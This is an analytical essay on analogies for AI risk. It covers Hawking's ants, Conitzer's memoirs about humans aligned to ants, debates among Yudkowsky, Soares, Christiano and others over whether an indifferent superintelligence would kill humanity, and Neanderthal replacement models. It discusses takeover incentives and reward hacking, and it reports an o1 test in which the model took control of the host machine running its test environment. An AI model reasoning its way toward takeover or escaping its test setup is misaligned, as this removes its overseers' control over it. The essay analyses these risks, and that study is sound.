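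Dams have put people in the position of Hawking's ants. In 2000 the World Commission on Dams, an independent body of experts, estimated that dams had displaced between 40 and 80 million people. Unlike ants, these people could speak, and many protested, petitioned or went to court. Some got compensation and some projects were cancelled, but most of the dams were built anyway. The authorities did generally move people out before the water rose, which nobody does for an anthill unless the law protects it. People probably got this better treatment partly because they could speak and partly because officials gave some weight to their lives. The case suggests that being able to object improves how people are treated without giving them control over the project, but we can infer little from it about a builder who gives their lives no weight.

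The biggest difference between the ants' situation and ours is that people are deciding whether to create the builder, and with what goals. Hawking ended by asking that we not "place humanity in the position of those ants", advice that no ant could follow. In the full answer, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, he also asked the teacher to encourage her students to think about how to ensure that AI is used beneficially. The comparison is therefore misleading as a picture of the present, but it still works as a warning, since the advice only makes sense before the builder exists.

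### Conitzer's humans who serve ants

If the trouble with the planner is that ant colonies count for nothing, the remedy seems to be to make them count, but deciding exactly what should count is harder than it looks. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter written for a 2026 collection on the ethics of AI, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reverses the analogy. He supposes that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve them, and asks what success would look like by the ants' own concepts. Humans who simply did what they themselves thought best for ants would not meet that standard. He works through seven short imaginary memoirs by humans living under this arrangement.

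The humans in the opening memoir are good at building bridges for the colony and spearing anteaters, but they have never studied anything else, so when the ants start dying of a disease they have no idea what to do. Conitzer then gives the humans more freedom and a strong sense of satisfaction whenever they kill an anteater. They breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies so that they can kill more. Alignment researchers call this reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. In the usual paper-clip story, Conitzer notes, people could have seen the disaster coming, but ants could not have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

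In the next three memoirs the humans can't do anything so strange, and in each a fungus destroys many of the colonies. In one, the humans may study whatever they like but may only act as they did before, so they identify the fungus and go on building bridges. In another, they may only give the ants information. They convey where food and predators are, but they cannot explain infection. In the third, they may act on what they have learned, but only in ways the ants would recognize. They steer infected ants away from the colony, which isn't enough, and they can't use an antifungal because no ant could understand it.

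The humans may then do almost anything except alter the Ant Hill, which is sacred. They fill Mars with laboratories, intervene against volcanoes and meteorites, and plan to move the Earth as the sun ages. The ants are very safe and know nothing about any of this. Conitzer suggests that they might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills, but this arrangement permanently rules that out.

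In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it has decided that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand space travel would no longer be much like ants. If the Council gave up and simply maximized ant pleasure, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants rather than theirs.

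He therefore finds no fully satisfactory arrangement. If the humans may do only what ants can understand, they cannot give the help that matters most, but if they may do more, the ants' concepts can no longer guide what the humans do. He does not claim to have covered every possibility, and he assumes that each arrangement is technically feasible and that the ants' minds stay as they are. He also admits that some of the results are "actually not that bad". The ants with the sacred hill are far better off than the ants in Hawking's reservoir, and many people might accept a similar outcome for humanity.

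Conitzer suggests that many alignment researchers have a more modest machine in mind, such as one that beats people at engineering but understands the world less well in other ways. Their methods may suit that machine. For a superintelligence as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, he thinks alignment raises some of the hardest questions in philosophy, including whether there are moral facts that a machine could discover without our help. He does not conclude that the problem is hopeless, since computer scientists often find decent approximate solutions to problems they have given up on solving exactly.

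The analogy depends on whether the gap between people and a smarter AI is really as wide as the gap between ants and people. The fungus defeats the ants because nobody can explain infection to them, but people can learn. Conitzer doubts this reply, partly because physicists still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. That is weak evidence, because physicists still use the theory with great success, and people often make sensible choices about things whose workings they don't understand. A patient can agree to take an antifungal knowing only that it will probably cure her and might damage her liver. Conitzer's problem would still arise for options whose results, as well as their workings, were beyond human concepts. He points out that nobody can give an example of such an option, which is why he uses ants to illustrate the problem.

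## Whether an indifferent AI would wipe out humanity

A road builder has no use for the ants under the road, but Yudkowsky's best-known sentence describes a machine that does have a use for people: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you ..." The journalist Tom Chivers took the first six words as the title of his 2019 book about Yudkowsky and the people around him. The sentence summarizes an argument that a superintelligence could kill everyone without having anything against them. Critics mostly reply that such a machine could let people live while using almost none of its resources.

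### Where the sentence comes from

The sentence comes from *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter Yudkowsky wrote for a book on global catastrophes. The draft is dated 31 August 2006, but Oxford University Press published the book in 2008, so people also cite the chapter as Yudkowsky (2008).

In the pages before it, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that thinks a million times faster than people do. It works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from a laboratory, and uses them to assemble microscopic machinery that can build almost anything, including more of itself. He stresses that this is imagined, and guesses that it might take about a week. A machine with such tools could rearrange all the matter in the solar system, which he says would be fatal unless the machine took account of the effect on people. So he meant the atoms literally.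 Anyone who doubts that such machinery can exist has a reason to doubt the literal version, though people could also die without it.

Earlier in the chapter, Yudkowsky described evolution in similar words. Natural selection "isn't friendly, nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you alone". He was arguing against people who think up reasons why any powerful AI would be kind, and he compared them to biologists before the 1960s who expected natural selection to produce pleasant results. Some of those biologists thought that animals had fewer young so that the group would not run out of food. But animals that hold back usually leave fewer descendants than animals that don't, so the restraint tends to die out. Natural selection also produced the malaria parasite, though it has no feelings about anyone.

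Yudkowsky also warned in the chapter against the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the machine would have to want to bake them. One of his examples is the argument that people should not build AI because it could overwhelm all human resistance. By that standard, a machine's ability to use your atoms for something else doesn't show that it would, because it also needs a reason to.

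He gave the reason more plainly in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan (2016), who quotes him as saying that a machine with the goal of making paper clips could make them from your atoms, so leaving you alive "represents an opportunity cost". An opportunity cost is what you give up by not putting something to its best alternative use. Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". But opportunity costs can be very large or very small, and most people incur small ones every day without noticing.

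Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument again at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On the book's website, *Resources for Chapter 5* lists questions that the chapter answers, including what motive an AI would have for wiping people out, whether people would still be valuable to it as trading partners, and why it wouldn't leave them alone in such a big universe. The authors reject all these reasons for hope, and they state their conclusion in the title without a "probably".

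### Fuel, a frozen planet and the next superintelligence

Soares had already answered the question about motive in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which considers an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity and other sentient life. He gives separate reasons why such an AI would kill us, each enough on its own.

One reason an indifferent AI might kill us is that living things are fuel. Soares recalls, from a calculation he says he hasn't redone for years, that burning a square metre of living matter gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on a square metre. That is about right for land. The world's living things hold roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning them all would release about 2 × 10²² joules, or some eight days of the sunlight that reaches the land. But the Sun gives off that much energy in about 50 millionths of a second, so the fuel would add very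 little for an AI that could use the Sun's whole output. People's bodies would also supply few atoms, since they make up less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass.

Soares replies that an indifferent machine could take both the Sun and the living things, as long as the living things gave more energy than it took to collect them. The living things would also be available first. According to the transcript of a follow-up to his interview on the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky said that a machine that used up the accessible energy on the Earth's surface could start colonizing the universe slightly earlier. The universe is expanding, so galaxies keep passing out of reach, and a machine that left earlier would reach a few more of them.

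An indifferent AI could also kill people by making Earth uninhabitable. Soares expects that a machine wanting a great deal of energy would surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere). Anyone still alive would then freeze. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the post that he thinks the by-products of very fast industrial growth on Earth are a much more plausible cause of death than the Dyson sphere.

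An indifferent AI could wipe out humanity through waste heat alone. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and the world now uses about 20 trillion watts. If machines used 300 times as much, say from nuclear fuel, the heat would warm the planet by something like 10 degrees. Energy use that doubled every year would reach that level in a little over eight years. As when people destroy an anthill by building on it, the harm would be a side effect, but it would reach this scale only if the AI had a goal that kept it building without end.

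Soares's remaining reason is that people who have just built one superintelligence might build another. He doubts that humanity alone would stand a chance against the first, but thinks a second could cause the first trouble. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them all indefinitely while they tried to get around the surveillance. The researcher Carl Shulman disagreed in the comments. He wrote that a machine civilization could assign several superintelligent police officers to every human being, and that this would not take a lot of resources compared with feeding that person.

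This last reason would be strongest while the machine was still weak and people could do it the most harm, but that is also when it would need them most. AI Impacts has pointed out that if everyone in a society like today's suddenly died, the AI would probably be doomed as well. Like today's machines, it would still depend on people for electricity and chips. In Yudkowsky's scenario it has replacements for people within about a week, so whether the objection matters depends largely on how fast a machine could build them.

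### What it would cost to leave people alone

The Earth catches just under half a billionth of the Sun's light, a share equivalent to about one second in seventy years. This is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is π*R*² / 4π*d*², or (*R* / 2*d*)². The Earth's radius *R* is about 6.4 million metres and its distance *d* from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so the share is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave a gap for the Earth's daylight and lose only that share of the energy.

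Besides leaving a gap, the machine would have to build its industry more slowly to keep the Earth habitable. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated that roughly one five-billionth of the reachable universe becomes unreachable each year, so a month's delay would lose the machine about one part in 60 billion. Christiano estimated that killing humanity would gain the machine, in total, between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its eventual resources.

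He then pointed out that a trillionth of the world's annual income is about $100, and that people spend far more than that on preserving the environment and on showing respect to gods they are pretty sure don't exist. If sparing humanity takes such a small share of a machine's resources, he argued, its slightest preference about whether people live will outweigh anything it would gain from their atoms. He thought the argument should have been about that preference, which Soares had hardly discussed.

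Trade could also give a machine a reason to spare people. Ordinary trade is unlikely to help, for reasons that Yudkowsky gives, but critics suggest that a machine that expected to meet powerful aliens one day might keep humanity alive in case the aliens valued it, or because they might be readier to trust a machine that had not killed its makers. Some researchers go further and argue for acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate still cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. Christiano suggested, for example, that humans who kept control in some other part of reality might run simulations of AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and reward those that behaved kindly. An AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a small reason to be kind. Soares said that one version of this reasoning seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked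 at it closely. The theory is untested, and human survival is a lot to rest on it, but a machine would not have to find it very likely if sparing people took only half a billionth of the sun's output.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, finds both the trade arguments and slight kindness plausible. In a comment under Soares's post, he gave a very rough estimate that if misaligned AI took over, there would be a 50 percent chance of it killing more than 99 percent of people and a one-third chance of it killing everyone. He later lowered the first figure to about 20 percent. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he concludes that large fractions of humanity would die but that "literal human extinction seems unlikely".

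None of these people thinks a takeover would be safe. Christiano gave it about an even chance of killing billions, and Greenblatt called depending on an AI's kindness "totally insane". Greenblatt also says moving from a 90 percent chance of extinction to a 10 percent chance probably shouldn't change what anyone does about AI. That is true for someone who thinks losing control of the future is nearly as bad as dying, but someone who mainly wants their children to live would care a good deal about the difference.

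### Bernard Arnault and the $77

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) responds to the claim that a superintelligence would have no need of the Earth because the solar system is so large. It compares the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77.18 of the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who had about $170 billion at the time. The two fractions are about equal, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send you $77.18 just because he is rich.

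Yudkowsky also considers whether people could earn their sunlight by trading with the AI. Economists since David Ricardo have shown that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, it can trade 30 of the buns for 15 of the 45 hot dogs that Sylvania makes. Each country then has the same food as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

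The calculation depends on the Sylvanians staying where they are. If Freedonian settlers could work Sylvania's land at Freedonian speed, they would produce in 26 hours what the Sylvanians produce in 50, and Freedonia might gain far more by driving the Sylvanians out than the hour it saves by trading with them. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses. Ricardo's law held throughout the twentieth century, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 25 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and cars did the work for less than the cost of hay. People would similarly have to produce more with their share of the sunlight than a superintelligence could, which is hard to believe.

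Yudkowsky's argument about trade is convincing, but his comparison with Arnault is less so. As a reader pointed out under the essay, Arnault has given large sums to charity. Another reader estimated these at about a tenth of a percent of his fortune, which is more than a million times the share in question. But Yudkowsky's narrower point was that Arnault will not spend $77 on a goal that means nothing to him, and could not spend it on everything, since his money would run out after about two billion things. One commenter imagined a future GPT-100 making the same point to humanity, saying that if it gave people an Earth, all the earlier models would want one too.

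But people would differ from a cause picked at random out of two billion, because they would have made the machine and would be asking to keep what they already have. Both facts make it more likely that the machine would have some preference about them, though they don't settle what it would be.

The essay's argument also depends on some AI trying to capture all the sunlight it can. An AI that sought only a few gigawatts would leave the Earth in daylight whether or not it cared about people. Yudkowsky replies that companies will not stop at such AIs, because ones that push harder are more profitable. He cites a 2024 test in which OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a computer program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a way to control the machine running the test, and started a new copy of the program with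 a command that printed the text. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but the model was after one piece of text, so it is weak evidence that such training produces unlimited goals. Yudkowsky also argues that even a lazy AI might build an energetic one to serve it. This is a better reason to worry, because a single successor that sought all the sunlight would be enough.

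### No concern or a little

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree more than the tone of their exchanges suggests. Christiano accepts that a machine might care nothing for people and kill them for resources, though he thinks this less likely than other ways of dying. Yudkowsky accepts that sparing people would take few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, he notes, so a machine could keep 8 billion people alive with 800 billion watts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth. He writes that Arnault could buy a $77 cookie if he wanted to, but that almost everything depends on whether he wants to. The size of the solar system matters very little on either view. They disagree about whether the machine would care about people a little or not at all.

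On *Bankless*, Yudkowsky conceded that a tiny fraction of care would be enough to spare humanity, but he said that getting a machine to care a tiny bit is the same problem as getting it to care completely. He compared it to a computer that usually runs the old operating system DOS and occasionally runs Windows 11. Somebody would still have to write all of Windows 11. Soares thinks that a tiny amount of care is almost as hard to produce as complete alignment.

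The comparison with Windows holds if concern for people is a complicated design that only appears when engineers put it there on purpose, because wanting less of it then doesn't make it easier to build. Christiano doubts that concern is like that. He expects a machine's preferences to be messy, with many parts that nobody planned, and he sees plenty of ways for one of them to be about the civilization that made it. His main example is humans. Evolution didn't specifically select people for kindness to weaker creatures, yet they spend a little on the welfare of animals that can do nothing for them. One species is a small sample, but it is the only one available, and it counts against the view that slight kindness is a fluke.

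Soares partly conceded the point in his reply. He considers it "moderately likely" that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doubts that it would care about humans themselves. People who wanted to preserve nature, he says, might still change it a great deal, for instance to end the suffering of wild animals, and an AI that was fond of humanity might similarly keep an improved copy. For example, companies train today's systems partly on people's approval, so a future system could end up caring about expressions of approval, and it could get those from something that needs far fewer resources than a person.

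A machine's slight preferences about people could also harm them. Christiano notes that if the stakes for the machine are this small, a slight wish for people to be dead would be as decisive as a slight wish for them to live. A machine could also value people in unpleasant ways. One commenter under Yudkowsky's essay complained that those who expect AIs to keep people alive out of slight concern seldom mention fates worse than death.

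If a machine has exactly no concern for people and wants as much energy and matter as it can get, it would wipe out humanity, and pointing out how few resources sparing people would take does not weaken that conclusion. But "exactly no concern" is a very precise claim about a mind that nobody has built. Soares says that his post does not argue for it, and that without it his argument does not show that everyone will probably die. Shulman complained that the public hears the conclusion without the condition. Evidence from humans and from messy training makes the condition doubtful, but an AI could care about the wrong thing in many ways, so survival is doubtful too. Nobody has shown enough to justify near-certainty in either direction, and Christiano's even odds of billions of deaths seem easier to defend than the title of the 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

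### Killing on purpose without hatred

An AI that took people's atoms, or killed people to stop them from building a rival, would be acting as deliberately as someone who poisons fire ants, even if it did not hate them. The harm would be an accident only if it came from the freezing or overheating of the Earth.

People who are in danger only of being overlooked can try to protect themselves by getting noticed or moving away, but people whom an AI regards as a threat might be safer unnoticed, and can't easily promise to be harmless. The threat that Soares describes comes from people knowing how to build a superintelligence, whatever their intentions, and they can't credibly promise to forget that.

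The causes of death that Christiano considers most likely are generally deliberate or come from conflict. A weak AI might threaten people during a takeover to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or it might kill them because it sees no other way to be sure they won't resist. Several AIs might fight one another and, to win, seize resources that people need. An AI might also want something unrelated to maximizing resources, such as turning this planet in particular into a data centre.

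The half-billionth figure assumes a single machine that has already won and has the whole Sun to itself, so it doesn't measure what a machine would give up by sparing people in these cases. Christiano points out that growing a few days faster makes almost no difference to what a civilization of machines eventually has, but could decide which of two rival machines ends up with most of it. A machine with a rival might care about people a thousand times more than it would need to in peacetime and still decide that waiting for them was too risky.

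## Neanderthals and replacement by a rival species

Machines may compete with one another for land and energy, and people who compare humanity with the Neanderthals fear that machines will compete with us too. The neuroscientist and writer Erik Hoel made this comparison in February 2023 in *I am Bing, and I am evil*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. Microsoft had just released a chatbot that told a user to obey it, and Hoel argued that companies should not get to decide whether humans have competitors. He compared building such machines to Neanderthals welcoming modern humans into their camp with "food and a comfy fire" and looking forward to the advances in hunting that their guests would bring.

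Hoel writes that modern humans "almost certainly killed" the Neanderthals, but allows that they may only have hunted better while the Neanderthals dwindled. He says the Neanderthals are dead either way. The difference still matters, because an army or a treaty may protect people from an attacker but does little against a competitor who is better at getting food. Richard Coyne, who writes about digital technology, likened Hoel's story to science fiction about alien invaders and to the history of colonialism, in which the newcomers mostly did attack.

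In his 2015 TED talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom asked why the Neanderthals had not switched humanity off. His question is about control rather than replacement, and it could be asked equally well about any animal that humans have harmed. The Neanderthal example does add the difficulty that somebody has to notice the danger in time. Neanderthals shared Europe with modern humans for several thousand years, and no one who lived through part of that period could have seen where it was heading.

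Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has raised the idea of replacement without mentioning Neanderthals. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post from before OpenAI existed, Altman (2015) wrote that "if humans are no longer the most-fit species, we may go away". In "The Merge", a 2017 post quoted in Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, he made the better-known remark that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, "they are going to have conflict". This assumes that machines would want to dominate, which many people dispute, but a species can also lose its place to another that has no such wish.

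### How a newcomer replaces a resident without planning to

A species' niche is the way it makes its living, including what it eats and where. The Neanderthal comparison rests on the claim that a newcomer can replace a resident species with the same niche merely by being better at filling it. The Russian biologist Georgy Gause showed this in the 1930s with single-celled organisms called *Paramecium*. Two species each did well alone in a tube of food, but when he put them together, one increased and the other died out, although neither attacked the other. When he paired the losing species with a third that fed in a different part of the tube, both survived.

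The result of competition between two species depends on how much their needs overlap. Suppose a valley can feed 1,000 residents or 1,500 newcomers, and each newcomer uses *a* times as much of the residents' food as a resident does. Once the newcomers have filled the valley, the last few residents can increase only if 1,500 × *a* is less than 1,000. If both hunt the same deer, *a* is 1 and the residents die out. If the newcomers get half their food from fish that the residents never eat, *a* is 0.5 and there is room for some residents.

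Machines don't need food, but they use land, water and energy, which people also need. If each machine used a thousandth of what a person needs, 8 trillion machines would use as much as 8 billion people. Different needs therefore protect the resident species only while the newcomers are few, and copying a machine is much faster than raising a child. Hoel imagines an escaped chatbot that starts by copying itself about a million times.

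### What happened to the Neanderthals

Radiocarbon dates from across Europe suggest that the last Neanderthals died between about 41,000 and 39,000 years ago. Modern humans had reached what is now Germany by about 47,000 years ago, so the two overlapped for several thousand years, though probably for much less time in any one place.

Modern humans had met Neanderthals long before they replaced them. They entered western Eurasia more than 200,000 years ago, according to Pioneer Works' *Close Encounters in the Fourth Dimension*. Around 100,000 years ago they were burying their dead in caves in what is now Israel, but by 60,000 years ago Neanderthals were living in the same region. If modern humans had some inborn advantage all along, it did not help them much for well over 100,000 years. Something must have changed later, perhaps their numbers, their tools, how widely they traded and shared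 ideas, or their brains. By analogy, an early failure by AI to displace people would be poor evidence of safety, especially as engineers keep improving the machines.

Little direct evidence supports Hoel's first version, in which modern humans killed the Neanderthals. Archaeologists have not found any site where modern humans clearly massacred Neanderthals. One man buried in Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a cut in a rib that may have come from a thrown spear, a weapon that researchers associate with modern humans, but one wound is weak evidence about a whole continent. Some killing probably happened, since people have fought in most times and places. Bones from this period are so rare that even a good deal of killing could have left no trace.

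Genetic evidence indicates that Neanderthals lived in small, often isolated groups, and geneticists estimate that at most times there were only a few thousand breeding adults. The parents of one Neanderthal woman from Siberia were as closely related as half-siblings. Neanderthals also had children with modern humans. People whose recent ancestors lived outside Africa get 1 to 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals, or slightly more, and most of it comes from mixing roughly 50,000 to 43,000 years ago. Different people carry different pieces, which together make up at least a fifth of the Neanderthal genome.

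### Chance and small numbers

Small populations can die out on their own. In 2019 the philosopher of science Krist Vaesen and colleagues tested whether this could have happened to the Neanderthals. They simulated populations of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 individuals, with no modern humans present, for up to 10,000 years. They based the birth and death rates on those of modern hunter-gatherers.

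Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest population. The researchers then added Allee effects, which are the disadvantages of a small population, such as difficulty finding a mate. If a quarter or fewer of the women gave birth in a given year, populations of up to 1,000 could die out. When they combined inbreeding and Allee effects with random swings in births, deaths and the sex ratio, populations of every size they tried could die out.

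If that is the full explanation, the Neanderthals are no use as a comparison for AI, because they would have disappeared even if modern humans had stayed in Africa. But this is hard to believe, because Neanderthals had lived in small groups in Europe for at least 250,000 years. If they had faced even odds of extinction every 10,000 years, their chance of lasting that long would have been about one in 33 million. Presumably groups often died out and neighbours moved into the empty land. Vaesen and colleagues accept that modern humans may have made matters worse in ways they left out, for example by cutting groups off from each other.

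In a 2017 model by the biologists Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman, Neanderthals and modern humans are equally capable. Bands die out at random, and another band of either species takes the vacant territory. The species differ only in that a few modern human bands keep arriving from Africa, while no Neanderthals go the other way. Given enough time, the Neanderthals always disappear, because migrants can bring modern humans back to Europe if they die out there, but no outside population can replace the Neanderthals.

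Kolodny and Feldman's explanation does not depend on intelligence, so if they are right, the Neanderthals' disappearance does not support the idea that a cleverer species takes over. Machines could still replace people without being better than them at anything, if companies kept making more machines while the number of people stayed the same or fell. Hoel's Neanderthals would be wise to consider how many more guests were coming, as well as how clever the first ones were.

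### Climate and competition

Some researchers have blamed climate swings for the Neanderthals' extinction. Between 50,000 and 35,000 years ago, the North Atlantic region repeatedly warmed by many degrees within decades and then cooled again. If these swings caused the extinction, the analogy would fail, since no rival would have been responsible. However, Neanderthals had survived many earlier swings.

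In 2020, the climate physicist Axel Timmermann compared the possible causes of the Neanderthals' extinction. He simulated the spread of Neanderthals and modern humans across a grid of the land, with temperature and vegetation changing as they did in the last ice age. The two populations could grow, migrate, interbreed and compete for food. He ran the simulation repeatedly with different settings to see what each process contributed. The abrupt climate swings did serious damage in some places, especially northern Europe, but did not cause the extinction as a whole. He got a realistic extinction only when he made modern humans considerably better than Neanderthals at getting scarce food.

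This result supports the analogy best. A newcomer used the same niche more effectively, and the resident species died out without anyone having to plan it. But Timmermann chose how much better modern humans were at getting food, and the simulation doesn't explain why they were better. They may have been more intelligent, but they may also have had better weapons and clothing, a more varied diet, or friends in distant groups who could help in a bad year.

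Those other advantages could also have come from larger numbers, because useful inventions arise more often and are forgotten less often where more people know each other. In that case, the analogy would be a warning about machines that share what they learn with millions of copies, whether or not any one of them is smarter than a person.

### Brain size

Neanderthal brains were at least as large as ours, with an average skull capacity of 1,400 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,350 in people today. This does not mean they were cleverer than us, because Neanderthals were heavily built and larger bodies tend to go with larger brains. Modern humans of the time also had big brains. Neanderthal brains were longer and lower than ours, and some researchers think Neanderthals used more of the brain for vision and for controlling their bodies.

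They also did many things once thought unique to modern humans. They made glue from birch bark and string from plant fibres, and they killed elephants far larger than any alive today. None of this proves that they were our equals, and a small difference in planning or language would be hard to see in stone tools and bones. But using the Neanderthals to show what a superior intelligence does to an inferior species relies on a difference that nobody has measured. In one respect that makes the case more worrying, because any difference was much smaller than the one people expect between a superintelligence and us.

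### Absorption

The newest of these models, published in 2025 by Andrea Amadei, Giulia Lin and Simone Fattorini, explains the disappearance by interbreeding. In this mathematical model, small groups of modern humans keep joining Neanderthal populations and having children there. The Neanderthals' genes become almost completely diluted within 10,000 to 30,000 years, even though neither side has any advantage.

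If newcomers make up 1 percent of the parents in each generation, the share of the original ancestry left after *t* generations is 0.99 to the power *t*. At 25 years per generation, 10,000 years is 400 generations, and 0.99⁴⁰⁰ is about 0.018, so less than 2 percent is left. If newcomers arrive at half that rate, the same decline takes about twice as long.

This account has two weaknesses when applied to Europe. The overlap lasted less than 10,000 years, and after 5,000 years at the 1 percent rate, about 13 percent of the Neanderthal ancestry would remain. It also implies that the last Neanderthals had a good deal of recent modern human ancestry. In 2018 geneticists published the genomes of five who lived between about 47,000 and 39,000 years ago, and found no sign of any. More such genomes may turn up, but for now absorption seems to have happened alongside the extinction, mostly through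 Neanderthal ancestors in modern human groups.

If the Neanderthals had disappeared by interbreeding with modern humans, it would be odd to call them victims, since their descendants would be alive today. People can't have children with machines, but Altman hopes for something similar. In a 2017 post, he describes a choice for humanity between fading into "an evolutionary tree branch" and merging with machines, perhaps by connecting them to our brains. The Neanderthals' share of living people's DNA is not a very encouraging precedent, because a merger in which humanity contributed 2 percent of the result would feel to many people like an extinction.

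### Would conflict be too costly?

A debate about the Neanderthal comparison took place in July 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, had asked when a machine would have good reason to try to take over the world. He pointed out that the usual arguments assume a takeover would be very easy. If a takeover might fail, the machine has to consider how bad failure would be and how well it could do without attempting one.

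A machine that values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and an ordinary law-abiding existence at 70 should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 70 percent. Matthew Barnett, who has worked on forecasting AI, argued in the comments that the law-abiding option would be a good one. A machine that wanted paper clips could sell its work and buy a huge number of them. War is wasteful and risky by comparison, he wrote, and other machines would have reasons to oppose an attempt to seize everything. He also expected any wars to be between mixed coalitions of humans and machines.

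Erich Grunewald replied that all of this was true of the Neanderthals. Violence against them was dangerous, and they had good reason to fight back. Trade would have been safer, and no single human was in charge. Yet the Neanderthals went extinct, "largely due to the activities of" modern humans. He called the analogy imperfect and inconclusive, and added that machines, like modern humans, might outnumber their rivals and multiply faster.

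Grunewald assumes in his reply that modern humans caused the extinction. Vaesen and colleagues' simulation casts some doubt on this, though Timmermann's supports it. It is also unclear whether trade failed to save the Neanderthals, because there is little sign that the two species traded much. They had no courts to enforce a bargain and perhaps no common language. Barnett was describing a world with contracts and police, so the Neanderthals' extinction does not show whether those work.

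Grunewald is right, though, on the more important point that the prospect of heavy losses in a war protects the weaker side only from attack. Rival hunters could take more of the deer without fighting, and a Neanderthal band that starved as a result would have been no better off for the peace. Barnett makes a strong case against expecting a sudden violent takeover, but the Neanderthals may have died out without one.

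Barnett then distinguished two claims. He accepted that a less intelligent population *sometimes* dies out through competition and violence with a more intelligent one. He rejected the claim that this happens *by default* unless the more intelligent population shares the other's values, which he said many people who worry about AI believe. The Neanderthals' extinction alone could prove the first claim if they really were less intelligent, though Barnett thought the evidence for that was weak. Showing that the second claim is even probable would take many cases.

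Barnett also reverses the comparison, imagining that people bring back the Neanderthals, engineer them to be smarter and stronger than us, and welcome them into society, where they eventually become numerous enough to defeat us if they united. He would still doubt that they would exterminate us in the near or medium term, even if their values were quite different from ours. He says anyone who expected them to do so should have to explain how and why, and that the same applies to anyone who expects it of AI.

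This demand is fair to make of someone who predicts a massacre, but it has less force against a prediction of replacement, which could have an ordinary explanation. If the new Neanderthals were better at every job and had more children, they might come to own nearly everything within a few centuries while obeying every law. Barnett's example is also reassuring partly because Neanderthals would love their children and get bored and tired, as we do. One commenter said that a Neanderthal takeover didn't seem very bad to him. Few people would say that so readily about a machine they knew nothing about, and how closely machines will resemble us is disputed.

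Barnett does not think that a peaceful takeover by machines would be very bad in itself. If robots had the same inner lives as people, he argued, we would have no more reason to object to their getting rich than to other humans doing so. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed about such robots but was still alarmed that machines that had gained power peacefully might later decide that humans used too many resources. They could then reduce people's rights by legal means, cull them, and keep a small population in something like a nature reserve. His worry is reasonable because the protection Barnett relies on comes from laws, and whoever ends up with nearly all the wealth will probably have a large say in those laws.

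### Did humans displace every other large-brained ape?

Our other extinct relatives provide more cases. Modern humans are the only surviving members of the genus *Homo*, as John Lanchester notes in the London Review of Books' *Twenty Types of Human*. Hoel says that there were nine human species 300,000 years ago. A commenter under a forum post titled *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* wrote that since our line split from that of the chimpanzees about 7 million years ago, "we" have displaced and extinguished every other highly social ape that evolved with a brain above about 400 cubic centimetres. He expected us to suffer "the same fate as Ardipithecus or Paranthropus or Homo habilis" if machines began to compete with us.

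*Ardipithecus*, *Homo habilis* and *Paranthropus* are poor examples of replacement by a rival species. *Ardipithecus* lived more than 4 million years ago and had a brain smaller than 400 cubic centimetres. *Homo habilis* and *Paranthropus*, a relative with huge chewing teeth, were gone long before *Homo sapiens* appeared around 300,000 years ago. Earlier members of our own line may have played a part in their disappearance, but *Homo habilis* may have been our ancestor, and a species that evolves into another has not lost to a rival. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* also coexisted around Lake Turkana in Kenya for roughly half a million years, and *Paranthropus* lived alongside early humans for over a million years, probably because it ate different food.

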